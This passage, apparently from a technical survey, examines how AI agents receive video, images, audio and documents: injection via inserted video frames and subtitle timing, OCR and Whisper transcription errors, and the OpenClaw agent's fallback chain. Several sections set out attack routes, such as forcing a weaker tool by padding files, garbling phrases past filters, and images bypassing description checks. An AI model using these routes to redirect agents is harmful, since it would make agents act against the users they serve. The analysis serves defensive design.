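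Shrinking the videos to 360 lines, as a platform might do after an upload, cut the attack's success rate with AKS from 94% to 46%. The best of the seven defences the researchers tested combined the scores of several vision models and lowered the rate from 93% to 78%. An attacker who expected either measure could allow for it when calculating the changes, so these reductions may not last.

Both studies concern content moderation. The models answered questions about videos, and the inserted clips showed harmful scenes rather than instructions to a model. The results do not show that anyone can hijack an agent this way.

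Relevance-guided sampling could nevertheless make injection easier, though neither study tested this. An attacker who can lower a frame's score may also be able to raise one, so that a frame containing an instruction is among the few selected. The attacker might not need to alter pixels, because a frame about the subject of the user's question should score well anyway.

### Direct tests of instructions in video

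In *ARGUS*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (December 2025) published a benchmark for images, audio and video. They wrote that existing work on multimodal injection had dealt only with images. For the video attack, they wrote an instruction on a plain background, turned it into a three-second clip and inserted the clip at the beginning, middle or end of a video. The user asked a question about the video, while the instruction told the model to print a string of random characters.

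Without a defence, Qwen2-VL-7B carried out the instruction in the video in 28.2% of cases. The video also reduced the share of correct answers to the user's question from 37.6% to 25.4%.

In *Erase the Injected Region* (October 2026), Hong, Ma and colleagues used the same benchmark to test two newer models that accept all three kinds of input. The table shows how often, in percent, each model at least partly followed the instruction when it had no defence.

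| Model | Video | Audio | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 29.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 18.7 | 12.4 | 9.4 |

Video had the highest rate for both models, but this does not establish that video is the more dangerous input, because the tests also differed in other ways. The image test put the instruction in a block of text beside the picture, while the video test used a clip that contained only the instruction. The user's questions also came from different datasets.

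Anyone watching would notice three seconds of text, so these tests measure whether a model follows an instruction in a video, not whether an attacker can hide one from viewers. None used a single-frame flash. The tests also used the same attack against every model and defence, and an attacker who adapted it to the target might succeed more often.

Cui, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *FCMBench-Video*, tested nine video models in a more realistic setting, a simulated credit check in which an applicant holds documents up to a phone camera. The benchmark contains 1,200 videos of roughly 20 to 60 seconds, and one task tests whether the models resist an instruction that appears in the last two seconds. An applicant would have a motive to show the camera such an instruction and could do so easily. However, the researchers warn that their test also measures recency bias, a tendency to give more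 weight to whatever came last. A model could fail because it obeyed the instruction or because it neglected the earlier documents.

There is little evidence on video compared with other inputs. Researchers have used images to hijack commercial agents that could send emails and read files, and newer work continues to test whether images can trigger actions. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026), for example, raised the average first-try success rate of image injections aimed at tool calls from 8.7% to 31.7% by showing the model the exact output the attacker wanted. Researchers have also used audio to make a commercial phone send its owner's location to an attacker. In the video tests, however, models only answered questions and had no tools to misuse. Rehberger did hijack a commercial product with a video, but the instructions reached it as text.

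An attack through video frames seems likely to work on a tool-using agent, because each frame reaches the model as an image and agents follow instructions in images. The success rate is unknown and would depend on which frames the software samples, how much detail remains after compression, and how much weight the model gives to one frame among many.

### The timing of subtitles

When text appears in a video may matter even if the model receives every frame. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreaks in *TempJail*, so their success rates don't measure injection, but their timing experiments are relevant. They kept the subtitles in five-second videos the same and changed only how long each one stayed on screen. The models received all the frames, so sampling could not have skipped any subtitles.

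With Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, the success rate rose from 52% when all the subtitles in the dialogue had equal time to 68% when the time was divided randomly. The difference is 8 requests out of 50, and the researchers tried three random divisions, so chance may account for some of it. In later tests, a search for the best timing raised the average rate on GPT-5 from 11% to 71%, which is too large a rise to dismiss as chance, although the search also gave the attacker many more tries.

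A test that places an instruction at one point in a video may give a poor estimate of the risk at other points. Developers who test their own agents should vary when the text appears and how long it stays on screen.

### The cost of denser or random sampling

Taking more frames reduces omissions, but each frame uses part of the model's input limit. If the software takes *N* frames with *P* tokens each, and the accompanying text has *L* tokens, then *N* × *P* + *L* must not exceed the limit. Developers with a fixed limit therefore have to balance the number of frames against the detail in each. Cao, Song and colleagues use a limit of 8,192 tokens as an example. If each frame is a 14 by 14 grid of 196 tokens, at most 41 frames fit. A 7 by 7 grid raises the maximum to 167, but small text may become illegible.

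Many current models accept far more input, which makes this choice easier. Cao, Song and colleagues note in their study of samplers that Qwen3-VL can take up to 2,048 evenly spaced frames. Over an hour of video, these would be about 1.8 seconds apart, so at least one would fall within any four-second scene. But processing more tokens still takes more compute. At 196 tokens per frame, all 3,600 frames of a two-minute video would come to 705,600 tokens.

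The number of frames needed depends on what the developer wants to catch. One frame every four seconds, or about 30 for a two-minute video, is enough to catch a four-second scene. This is only twice as many as 16 and seems well worth the extra processing, although the omission study shows that a model may still ignore the frames it receives. To be certain of catching a single-frame flash, the software would have to process every frame.

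Denser sampling also makes an injected frame more likely to reach the model. With 120 samples instead of 16, the chance of picking up one randomly placed frame rises from 0.4% to 3.3%, while the frame's share of the visual input falls from 1/16 to 1/120. The effect on safety depends on whether the model would still follow an instruction in one frame out of 120, which these studies did not test.

Random sampling takes no more computation than uniform sampling if the number of frames stays the same. Suppose the software divides the two-minute video into 16 equal stretches and draws one frame at random from each. The attacker then can't know which frame to alter, and a single altered frame has a 1 in 225 chance of being selected. Inserting one frame every second would raise the chance that the software selects at least one to about 42%, but viewers would probably notice the flicker. Random sampling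 does little to prevent omission, because the software would still miss a four-second scene about half the time.

With random sampling, the same video can produce different answers on different runs. Developers should save the selected frames so an investigator can later see what the model received.

Developers who use relevance-guided sampling can check a random selection of the frames that the sampler discarded. Cao, Song and colleagues recommend this check, but they did not test it among their seven defences. It would add to a method that already takes a lot of computation, because the software has to decode and score every candidate frame. In their tests, the sampler scored roughly 60 to 130 frames to keep 32.

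An OCR scanner can search sampled frames for instructions, but it must read the same frames the model receives. If the scanner draws its own random sample of 16 frames from 3,600, it will almost certainly miss a single altered frame that reached the model.

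## Misreadings and fallback chains when a hosted service is unavailable

Text extraction can also go wrong without an attacker. A tool can drop, change or add a word, and an agent that relies on the result may pay the wrong account. The risk grows when the usual tool stops working and another replaces it, because the agent may receive less accurate text with no sign that anything has changed.

### Missing, altered and invented content

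Missing content is in the source but not in the extracted version, like the expiry date that a text parser skips because it is stored as a picture. Altered content has a counterpart in the source but differs from it, like "Amante" for "a mountie". Invented content has no counterpart in the source.

A reader who has only the output can't tell that something is missing. Altered words sometimes look wrong, as "otoo accident" does, but an altered digit looks like any other digit. Invented text is also hard to spot because it usually reads well.

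Standard accuracy scores combine all three errors. For speech recognition, the word error rate is

(*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*,

where *S* is the number of words the tool replaced, *D* the number it left out, *I* the number it added, and *N* the number of words spoken. Two transcripts with the same rate can do very different amounts of harm, since one may misspell a few names while the other has lost a "not".

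Word error rate can't be calculated for a recording without speech, because *N* is zero. The correct transcript is empty, so any text the tool writes is invented. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) therefore counts how often a tool writes any text for such recordings. A tool can have an excellent word error rate on speech and still often invent text for recordings without it.

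### How accurately current tools read documents

OCR benchmarks often measure errors by edit distance, which is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct the output, divided by the length of the text. A distance of 0.08 means about 8 corrections per 100 characters.

*OmniDocBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark that compares three types of tool. Pipeline tools use separate programs for layout, text, tables and formulas. Specialised vision-language models are trained to convert whole pages, and general-purpose models can also do this alongside many other tasks. In the original tests, the pipeline tools Mathpix (a hosted service) and MinerU (open source) did particularly well, while most of the vision-language models failed on newspapers.

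*PaddleOCR-VL* (2025) reproduces later results on version 1.0 of the benchmark. The table shows edit distances for the text alone, and lower is better.

| Tool | Type | English pages | Chinese pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinerU (pipeline version) | Pipeline | 0.072 | 0.111 |
| Marker 1.7.1 | Pipeline | 0.085 | 0.293 |
| Dolphin | Specialised model | 0.092 | 0.204 |
| InternVL3-78B | General-purpose model | 0.117 | 0.210 |

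A chain that fell back from MinerU to Marker would lose little accuracy on English pages but make more than twice as many errors on Chinese ones. The general-purpose model was by far the largest of the four but did worst on English text, so model size is a poor guide to the order of fallbacks.

Since then, specialised models have come close to the maximum score. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) reports 96.83 out of 100 on version 1.6 for a system whose model has only 0.8 billion parameters, and 96.87 and 96.58 for two competitors, TeleOCR and OvisOCR2. *Document Parsing Unveiled* (2024), a survey with later updates, lists 90.80 on version 1.5 for Qwen3.5, a general-purpose model with 397 billion parameters. Scores from different versions aren't strictly comparable, but these suggest that a small specialised model on the user's own computer may read documents better than a much larger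 general-purpose one.

These scores come from easy pages. *FinixDoc* (2026) calls the documents in OmniDocBench relatively clean and tests financial documents, which are harder. *Dr. DocBench* (2026) assembled 4,514 difficult pages from books and scans in 14 languages for the same reason. The Xiaomi report gives three other specialised tools scores between 77 and 82 on Wild-OmniDocBench, a harder variant of OmniDocBench.

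Two of those tools show how an overall score can mislead. Logics-Parsing-v2 scored 77.10 with a text edit distance of 0.40, while HunyuanOCR-1.5 scored 77.62 with a text edit distance of 0.20. The overall score averages the marks for text, tables and formulas, and Logics-Parsing-v2 made up for its poor text with better tables and formulas. HunyuanOCR-1.5 is much better suited to an agent that has to copy a name from a letter.

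Another benchmark, olmOCR-Bench, avoids this averaging within a page. It contains 1,402 PDFs and 7,010 small tests that a program can mark as passed or failed. These tests are closer to what an agent needs, since a payment depends on a few particular characters being right.

### Sentences that nobody spoke

Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recognition model, predicts each word of a transcript from the audio and the words it has already written. When the audio contains little speech, Whisper can write plausible text that no one spoke, which researchers call a hallucination.

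Koenecke and colleagues (2024) ran more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on language disorders, through Whisper as it was in 2023. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence or implied a false authority. Invented text was more common in recordings with long pauses.

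*Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found invented sentences in 4 of 16 transcripts of whole conversations. In one, a woman talked about her mother's death, and Whisper added "My wife, whom I loved so much." Another ended with a subtitle credit. Neither addition contains an obvious recognition error, so a reader would need the recording to know that it is false.

Later studies have concentrated on recordings with no speech at all:

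- Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, played various sounds to Whisper and found that certain phrases kept recurring.
- *Calm-Whisper* (2025) used UrbanSound8K, a collection of city noises, and compared Whisper with Conformer-CTC-Large, a recogniser of a different design.
- Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, compared a small and a large version of Whisper.
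- *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested newer recognisers on a set of noise recordings.

The table shows the percentage of recordings for which each tool wrote text.

| Test | Speech recogniser | Recordings with invented text |
|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues | Whisper large-v3 | 40.3 |
| *Calm-Whisper* | Whisper large-v3 | 99.97 |
| *Calm-Whisper* | Conformer-CTC-Large | 13.52 |
| Aparin and colleagues | Whisper large-v3 | 86.88 |
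| Aparin and colleagues | Whisper small | 72.63 |
| *Whisper-Aware LLM* | Qwen3-ASR | 25.2 |
| *Whisper-Aware LLM* | Seed-ASR | 25.2 |
| *Whisper-Aware LLM* | FunASR | 29.3 |

The three rates for Whisper large-v3 were measured on different sounds, so only figures from the same test are comparable. Many of the invented transcripts are trivial. In the test with city noises, Whisper turned 55.2% of the recordings into the single word "so", and only 8.5% of its invented transcripts were longer than five tokens. In the tests by Barański and colleagues, common inventions included acknowledgements, which an agent waiting for spoken approval could mistake for consent.

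Aparin and colleagues found that the larger Whisper model invented text more often than the smaller one, although larger versions generally transcribe speech more accurately. A smaller tool in a fallback chain may therefore alter more words but invent fewer. Which tool is weaker depends on the kind of input and the kind of error.

Two tools may also share faults. As *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* explains, the developers of Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper trained them on Whisper's transcripts. Agreement between Whisper and one of these models is therefore weaker evidence that a sentence was transcribed correctly than agreement between two unrelated tools.

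Some remedies work fairly well. Barański and colleagues listed the recurring phrases and removed them from transcripts, though this method misses one-off inventions like the sentence about a wife. Aparin and colleagues adjusted Whisper's internal activations during transcription and lowered the rate for large-v3 from 86.88% to 27.33%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *Whisper-Aware LLM* proposes a model designed to recognise uncertain signals, which wrote text for 4.5% of the noise recordings. The model's developers also compiled those recordings, so the figure needs confirmation on other data.

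### How a fallback chain hides a fall in quality

A fallback chain keeps a service running when one tool fails. If a hosted tool is unavailable 2% of the time and a local tool 5%, and their failures are independent, both are unavailable 0.1% of the time. For a user who needs to know roughly what a voice message is about, a mediocre transcript is much better than none.

The same chain can be dangerous when a single character matters. Suppose an agent reads 22-character account numbers from invoices, such as German or British IBANs (international bank account numbers). If a tool misreads each character with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it reads the whole number correctly with probability (1 − *p*)²². This is about 80% when *p* is 1% and about 32% when *p* is 5%.

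Suppose the agent processes 1,000 invoices. The hosted tool reads 980 of them with an error rate of 1%. It is unavailable for the other 20, so a local tool reads those with an error rate of 5%.

| | Hosted tool | Local tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Account number correct | 786 | 6 | 792 |
| Account number wrong | 194 | 14 | 208 |

If the hosted tool had read every invoice, about 802 numbers would have been correct. The outage lowers overall accuracy by only one percentage point, which would be hard to notice in a monthly report, even though the agent got more than two thirds of the numbers wrong during the outage. This is silent degradation if neither the agent nor the user is told that the tool has changed.

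Real errors are rarely independent, and they cluster on crumpled pages and in faint print. If a tool misreads 5% of the characters on one page in five and none on the others, its average error rate is still 1%. It gets 86% of the account numbers right overall, instead of the 80% it would get if errors were spread evenly, but only 32% on the bad pages. An average from clean test documents is therefore a poor guide to how well the tool will read the page in front of the agent.

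An IBAN contains two check digits, which software can use to test the rest of the number. The test catches almost every error in a single character but misses about 1 in 97 random errors across several characters. If 5% of characters are misread, roughly 3 IBANs in 1,000 will be wrong and still pass. Amounts and dates usually have no check digits, and the test cannot detect a fraudster's own valid IBAN.

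### Four results that software can confuse

An ordinary fallback chain moves to the next tool when the current one returns an error or times out. It can't react to a bad result that the tool reports as a success.

| Result | What the software receives | How it can mislead the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Outright failure | An error, or no answer in time | The software continues without mentioning the missing content |
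| Empty result | A success with no text | The agent assumes that nothing was there |
| Truncated output | The first part of the text | The agent takes the part for the whole |
| Fluent but wrong text | A plausible, complete text | Nothing looks wrong |

Outright failure is the easiest of these to handle, provided that the software reports it, which agents have not always done. Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026) list a fix in version 2026.11.3 of the agent OpenClaw, dated 10 November 2026. Before the fix, a failed tool call that received no answer could end the user's turn as an apparent success.

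A text parser returns nothing for a blank page or for a scanned contract that consists only of images. If the software reports "no text" in both cases, an agent looking for a penalty clause may conclude that the contract has none. The software can tell the two apart by checking whether the page has any visible marks.

Truncated output is misleading because the part that remains is correct. An agent that receives the first eight pages of a ten-page contract can summarise them accurately and still miss the notice period on page nine. A marker such as "pages 1–8 of 10" adds only a few tokens and makes the truncation clear.

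Fluent but wrong text, such as the sentences Whisper invented, is the hardest kind of error to detect. To detect it, a fallback chain would have to compare the text with the source again, or with the output of an unrelated tool, which takes more time and money for every file.

### OpenClaw's media chain

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and talk to through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Its developers have documented its fallback chain in unusual detail. OpenClaw numbers its versions by year and month, so that OpenClaw's *v2026.7.1 Release Notes* (2026), for example, carry the date 13 July 2026. The most recent edition of OpenClaw's *Media understanding* mentions a change made in version 2026.8.1, so it describes that version or a later one. Together with OpenClaw's *Audio and voice notes*, it explains how a voice message reaches the model:

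1. OpenClaw picks the first audio attachment and ignores any others unless the operator (the person who sets up the agent) has chosen otherwise.
2. It skips recordings under 1,024 bytes and gives the agent a fixed placeholder text instead.
3. For each tool in turn, it compares the file with that tool's size limit, which is 20 MB for audio by default. If the file is too large, OpenClaw moves on to the next tool.
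4. It runs the first suitable tool and waits up to 60 seconds by default.
5. If transcription succeeds, it replaces the body of the message with a block labelled "Audio" that contains the transcript.

The operator can list the tools explicitly. In one documented example, OpenAI's gpt-4o-transcribe comes first and a local copy of Whisper's "base" version comes second. If OpenAI's service returns an error or takes too long, Whisper transcribes the recording.

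Without an explicit list, OpenClaw first tries the model that writes the agent's replies, if its provider supports audio. It then looks for hosted services the user has credentials for, starting with Groq and OpenAI, and finally for speech recognition programs installed on the computer. The last of these is Whisper's own program, which uses the "turbo" model by default.

This automatic selection is more cautious during an outage than an explicit list. If OpenClaw finds a problem with the credentials or settings before it uploads the recording, it can try another tool. Once a hosted service has started on the recording, OpenClaw reports a failed upload or server error and does not send the recording elsewhere. The user then gets no transcript, but avoids the risks of a chain that always continues, which could send a private recording to a second company or switch to a weaker tool unnoticed.

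The order in which OpenClaw tries local transcription programs can change even if the settings stay the same. OpenClaw puts whisper-cli first only if it has detected that program using the computer's graphics hardware since the agent started. After a restart, another program, sherpa-onnx, may therefore transcribe the first recording. The two programs may use different models, so the same voice message could produce different transcripts before and after a restart.

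#### Trimmed descriptions and skipped files

For images and videos, the tool usually writes a description, which OpenClaw limits to 500 characters by default. This is about 80 words, enough to describe a simple photograph but not to reproduce a page of small print. Audio transcripts have no limit unless the operator sets one. When OpenClaw extracts only part of a document, it adds a marker at the start to show that the text is incomplete. The documentation describes no such marker for a trimmed image or video description.

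A successful description also replaces the image in the agent's input. If the reply model can process images, OpenClaw normally skips the description and passes on the original image, unless the operator has explicitly listed an image tool. In that case, the reply model has to rely on the description's 500 characters. OpenClaw advises against this for screenshots and other images that need close inspection.

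Errors in media processing do not stop an OpenClaw agent from replying. In the current version, a failed, skipped or disabled attachment leaves a short marker in the model's input to show that something is missing. OpenClaw prints at most five markers per message, so that a sender can't fill the input with junk attachments, and summarizes the rest in one line that gives their number but not the reasons.

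In a separate record for other software, OpenClaw distinguishes recordings that a tool processed successfully but found empty from recordings that no tool processed. It also treats a recording as having no speech if its transcript is one of a few known artefacts, such as only the phrase "Transcribe the audio." This is a small version of the phrase list by Barański and colleagues.

#### Transcripts as commands

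OpenClaw accepts slash commands, such as /reset, which control the agent itself. When a voice message has no caption, OpenClaw checks its transcript for these commands, so a transcription error can affect the agent before the language model receives any text. Whether the speaker was allowed to give the command is a separate question. The risk of a false command is probably small, because the speech recogniser would have to write both the slash and the right word.

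In group chats, an operator can set an OpenClaw agent to respond only when someone mentions it by name. OpenClaw then transcribes voice messages to look for the name. If transcription fails, it checks only the typed text, so a voice message with no typed text would get no reply, and the sender could easily think the agent had ignored them.

OpenClaw is stricter with speech that it records in batches on Discord, another chat service. If it detects that part of the input is missing, it doesn't turn the rest into a command. Otherwise, it could treat "Delete the draft, no, wait" as "Delete the draft."

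### What changed between versions

The chain has changed several times in less than a year. OpenClaw's *Audio / Voice Notes* (2025), dated 5 December, describes a single transcription tool that the operator had to set up. OpenClaw's *Audio / Voice Notes* (2026), dated 17 January, describes an automatic chain. Both survive as unofficial copies, but later official editions confirm most of what they describe.

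| Documentation | Order of speech tools without an explicit list | Small bundled Whisper model |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | None | Not mentioned |
| January 2026 | Local programs, Gemini's command-line program, hosted services | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | Reply model, local programs, Gemini's command-line program, hosted services | Yes |
| Mid-2026 | Reply model, hosted services, local programs | Yes |
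| Version 2026.8.1 or later | Reply model, hosted services, local programs | Not mentioned |

The small model is Whisper "tiny", which whisper-cli used unless the operator supplied a better one. It has 39 million parameters, about one fortieth as many as Whisper large-v3. In January, OpenClaw tried local programs before hosted services, so someone who had installed whisper-cli might get transcripts from the tiny model even while paying for a hosted service. A spring 2026 edition of OpenClaw's *Media understanding* still put local programs first.

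By the middle of the year, OpenClaw had reversed the order, according to the edition of its *Media understanding* on the same documentation site as its *v2026.6.11 Release Notes* (2026), dated 30 June. The tiny model became a true fallback only with this change. The current documentation no longer mentions the tiny model, though the software may still include it. OpenClaw has also changed its default OpenAI transcription model, from gpt-4o-mini-transcribe in January to the more accurate gpt-4o-transcribe.

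Failures also became more visible. OpenClaw's *Media Understanding (Inbound)* (2026), dated 17 January, lists among its goals that the model always receives the original file. The mid-2026 edition adds that the reply continued unchanged when processing failed. Only the current edition mentions the markers for failed media and the notice for partial documents. The handling of scanned PDFs improved earlier. In spring, OpenClaw turned their pages into images but sent the model only a note that the images existed. By mid-2026, it passed the images to models that could process them.

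Old copies of the documentation remain online. A developer who read the January edition today would get the order of the tools backwards, so a security review should start from the documentation for the installed version.

### Whether an attacker could force the weaker tool

The documented rules suggest several ways an outsider could influence which tool reads a file. These are inferences, since none of the studies or documents discussed here tests them.

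The most obvious way to force a fallback is to send a file that is too large for the first tool. With OpenClaw's default settings, this would not work for audio, because every transcription tool has the same 20 MB limit and a larger recording goes to none of them. The attacker could only prevent transcription, and less than two minutes of uncompressed stereo audio at 48,000 samples per second would be enough to do that.

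When tools have different size limits, a sender can use file size to choose which one reads an image. OpenClaw's documentation gives two sample entries for reading images, one using GPT-6 Astra with a limit of 10 MB and the other using Gemini 3 Flash with a limit of 50 MB. If an operator put both in one list in that order, every image between 10 and 50 MB would go to Gemini 3 Flash. A sender could therefore send a smaller image to Gemini 3 Flash by padding the file past 10 MB, without changing how the picture looks. An operator can prevent this by giving every tool the same limit or by rejecting oversized files.

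Time limits are a less reliable way to trigger the fallback. A long recording might take a hosted service more than 60 seconds to process, after which an agent with an explicit list of tools moves on to the next one. But the local tool might also run out of time, especially on a slow computer, since Whisper has only 45 seconds in the documented example.

An attacker might also send so many files that a hosted service refuses further requests, use a format that one tool rejects and another accepts, or wait for a public outage. Poor sound quality would not trigger a fallback, because the chain treats a bad transcript as a success.

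OpenClaw recommends at least one fallback for each kind of media, such as a faster and cheaper model, to keep the service available. But it also advises against older or weaker media models for agents that have tools and handle untrusted input. An operator can follow both recommendations by choosing a strong model from a second provider as the fallback, or by removing the agent's tools while a weaker model is in use.

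### Whether a weaker reader would miss an injection

Forcing an agent to fall back on a weaker tool does not necessarily help an attacker, because that tool may fail to read the injected instruction. For example, a local speech recogniser that transcribes a distorted voice as nonsense would accidentally protect the agent. The small models that Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested in 2023 did not follow words written in an image, and in tests by Liu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite followed fewer of the competing voices than Gemini 3 Pro.

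The danger is greater when the weaker tool serves as the scanner. Suppose software runs OCR on each image, searches the extracted text for instructions, and passes the image to a vision model if it finds none. If the usual OCR service fails and the software falls back to an older program that misses slanted or faint text, an image with instructions written that way will pass the check, and the vision model can still read them.

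A weaker tool can also garble an instruction enough to get it past a simple filter. A filter that looks for an exact phrase of 40 characters finds it only if the tool reads every character correctly. If errors are independent, the chance of that is about 67% at a character error rate of 1% and 13% at 5%. A language model can usually understand a phrase with two wrong letters, so it might follow an instruction that the filter missed. Approximate matching reduces this problem but produces more false alarms.

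If OpenClaw fails to describe an image, it can still send the original to a reply model that processes images. An instruction in the image would then bypass any added filter that checks only the descriptions. The safe rule is to hold back any image whose check did not finish. This gap follows from OpenClaw's documented behaviour, but these sources contain no report of an attack that used it.

### What a chain should record

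A record of each extraction lets the agent, the user and a later investigator tell which kind of result they have. The table shows what the record might contain for a voice message of 12 minutes and 4 seconds.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Source | File fingerprint, size and duration | Connects the text to the exact file |
| Tool and version | Whisper base, local, with program version | Shows which errors to expect |
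| Reason for fallback | gpt-4o-transcribe gave no answer in 60 seconds | Separates an outage from a file that one tool can't handle |
| Outcome | Text found | Separates an empty recording from one that no tool processed |
| Truncation | Covers 0:00 to 9:30 of 12:04 | Shows what the agent hasn't received |
| Confidence | Low from 3:10 to 3:25, on Whisper's scale | Shows which passages need another check |

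A model's name doesn't always identify its version. One of OpenClaw's sample configurations uses "voxtral-mini-latest", a name that Mistral AI can assign to a newer model at any time. The chain should store the exact version if the hosted service reports it, and otherwise at least the date.

A confidence score of 0.9 from one tool does not mean the same as 0.9 from another, so a fallback chain should not apply the same threshold to both. A recogniser may also give a high score to a sentence it has invented. The model's internal activations may be a better signal, since Aparin and colleagues could use Whisper's to distinguish invented transcripts from real ones. An operator can read these activations in a local copy of Whisper, but not through a hosted service that returns only text.

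OpenClaw already keeps part of such a record. Its /status command shows which tool handled each kind of media and, for some local programs, what hardware it used. But users have to request this information. According to the documentation, the transcript block that reaches the model does not name the tool, so an agent about to make a payment is not told that the tool has changed.

The record should therefore accompany the text, so that the software can, for example, request a second reading before it uses an account number from a fallback tool. It also has to stay separate from the extracted text, because if the model received both in one block, a sender could write or speak a false record claiming that a reliable tool had read the whole file with high confidence.

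## Which recovered content may instruct an agent

A complete record of how software extracted a text doesn't establish whether an agent may follow the text's instructions. People often ask whether an agent can "trust" its input, which conflates authority (whether the content may instruct the agent), fidelity (whether it matches the source) and origin (who produced it and how it arrived).

### How authority, fidelity and origin come apart

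A browser agent might take a screenshot of an online shop that includes a banner with an instruction for AI assistants to add an extended warranty to every order. Even if the OCR result is perfect and the agent knows which shop runs the site, the instruction has no authority, because the shop has no right to decide what the customer buys.

A user is entitled to instruct an agent even when the request is badly transcribed. Suppose a user walking in the wind asks an agent to move a dentist appointment to Thursday, and the transcript reads "dentist disappointment". The agent should work out what the user meant, or ask.

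What the user said carries the authority, and the transcript is only evidence of it. If Whisper invents a "yes" in a silent stretch of the user's own recording, that "yes" has no authority, because the user never said it. The same is true of a slash command that OpenClaw finds in a faulty transcript of its owner's voice.

Origin also differs from sender. An agent's owner may, for example, forward a PDF that a stranger wrote. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* warns that an agent is at risk even if only its owner can message it, because the web pages, emails, attachments and pasted logs it reads can all contain hostile instructions.

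Content without authority can still be useful. An invoice doesn't give an agent the authority to pay it, but if the user authorizes the payment, the agent needs the account number on the invoice. Whether the money reaches the supplier then depends on whether the agent reads that number correctly and whether the invoice really came from the supplier.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) makes a similar division. Its condition of "instruction integrity" requires that every action trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. A separate condition requires that data in tool calls, such as an account number, be used in a way that respects its source. Another covers the agent's judgments; the paper's example is an agent that reviews research papers.

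### The argument that source settles authority

Developers could grant authority by type of input, for instance by obeying text and treating images as mere information. The case against this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Authority depends on who gives an instruction, and on whether the user or developer has allowed that person to instruct the agent.
2. A file format does not show who gave the instruction.
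3. Converting a file to text does not change who gave it.
4. Therefore, neither a format nor a conversion to text can give an instruction authority.

The first premise matches how people treat instructions at work. An employee who finds a note saying "transfer the deposit today" will want to know who wrote it. A company that accepts payment orders only in writing may seem to be an exception, since a spoken order from the finance director doesn't count there. But the format matters only because someone with authority over payments required it, and a stranger's written order still doesn't count.

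Software often ignores the third premise, even though it sounds obvious. Perplexity's Comet browser ignored it when handling text from screenshots, and a voice assistant ignores it when it labels all transcribed speech as user input. In both cases, the words get their authority from where a developer put them.

An agent can't verify where an instruction came from by reading it. Anyone can begin a PDF with "the user has approved the following steps", so the agent needs evidence from outside the file, such as the account that uploaded it. A model may still respond to such claims. Ye and colleagues found that the style of a text can influence a model more than the tag that marks the text's role.

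### What a format reveals about its source

The second premise is easier to dispute. An outsider normally needs the user's device or account to type into their chat window, whereas a microphone picks up anyone within earshot and a screenshot may include strangers' comments. The type of input is therefore some evidence of who gave an instruction.

This evidence can be strong enough to affect how a system should work. Suppose someone other than the user gives 1 in 1,000 typed commands and 1 in 50 spoken ones. An agent that obeyed 1,000 commands of each kind would obey an outsider once through the keyboard and 20 times through the microphone. Its developer would have good reason to require confirmation for more of the spoken commands.

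The second premise should therefore be weaker: a format is evidence of who gave an instruction, but it doesn't establish it. The conclusion survives, because what the format provides is evidence about origin. If an agent knows for certain that its user gave a command, it makes no difference whether the user typed it, said it or wrote it on paper. If the agent knows that a stranger gave it, typing doesn't help. In terms of probability,

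P(authorised | origin, format) = P(authorised | origin),

unless someone with authority has made the format a condition, as in the company that wants payment orders in writing.

Formats also differ in how easily a user can inspect them. A person can skim a one-page letter in seconds, but needs ten minutes to hear a ten-minute recording and will not catch a sentence shown on screen for a thirtieth of a second. This too mostly concerns fidelity and origin, because a user who can check the original is more likely to notice that the software misread a word or that someone has added a line.

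However, whether a user can inspect content does affect its authority in one situation. A user who tells an agent to follow a document gives the document some of their own authority, but that authority doesn't seem to extend to text the user had no way of noticing. If a recipe contains an extra step in white type, the user has agreed to the recipe without that step. This limit depends on what the user could perceive rather than on the file type, so it applies equally to white type in a PDF and a single frame in a video. A user who has listened to a whole recording can knowingly ask an agent to follow it.

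Agents often lack good evidence of who wrote the content they recover, so a developer may reasonably start from its format, for instance by having the agent follow instructions in an image only when the user asks it to. This rule is a cautious guess about who wrote the words, and better evidence should override it. Otherwise the agent will ignore a photo of the user's own handwritten note, and it may obey a stranger's paragraph that the user pasted as plain text.

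### Content that combines several sources

An agent summarises web pages, merges notes and writes plans, so it needs a rule for text that has more than one source. Information-flow control, an established method in computer security, attaches labels to data and updates those labels as a program combines the data. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses confidentiality labels to record who may observe the data and integrity labels to record which sources influenced it. Developers still have to decide how much authority each source has.

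*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) gives the usual rule for combining integrity labels. If *I*(*x*) is the label of *x*, then *I*(*x*) ⊑ *I*(*y*) means that *x* is more trusted than *y*. When a system combines *q*₁ and *q*₂, the result gets the label

*I*(*q*₁) ⊔ *I*(*q*₂),

the most trusted label that is no more trusted than either of the two. In the paper's example, a system combines a trusted file, clinical.txt, with an untrusted one, medical.txt, and the result is untrusted. It would be trusted only if both files were. For authority, this means that derived content has no more authority than its least trusted input.

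A transcript therefore has no more authority than the recording, and a summary of a web page has no more than the page. The rule also covers the agent's own words. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a picture to make a model repeat an attacker's instruction in its first answer, and under the rule that answer had no more authority than the picture.

The user's original request keeps its authority as long as the system stores it separately. Suppose a claims handler asks an agent to open a claim. The agent listens to the customer's message, then writes a plan to open the claim and pay £2,000 at once. The handler's request still authorises opening the claim. The payment came from the customer's message, and including it in the agent's own plan doesn't authorise it.

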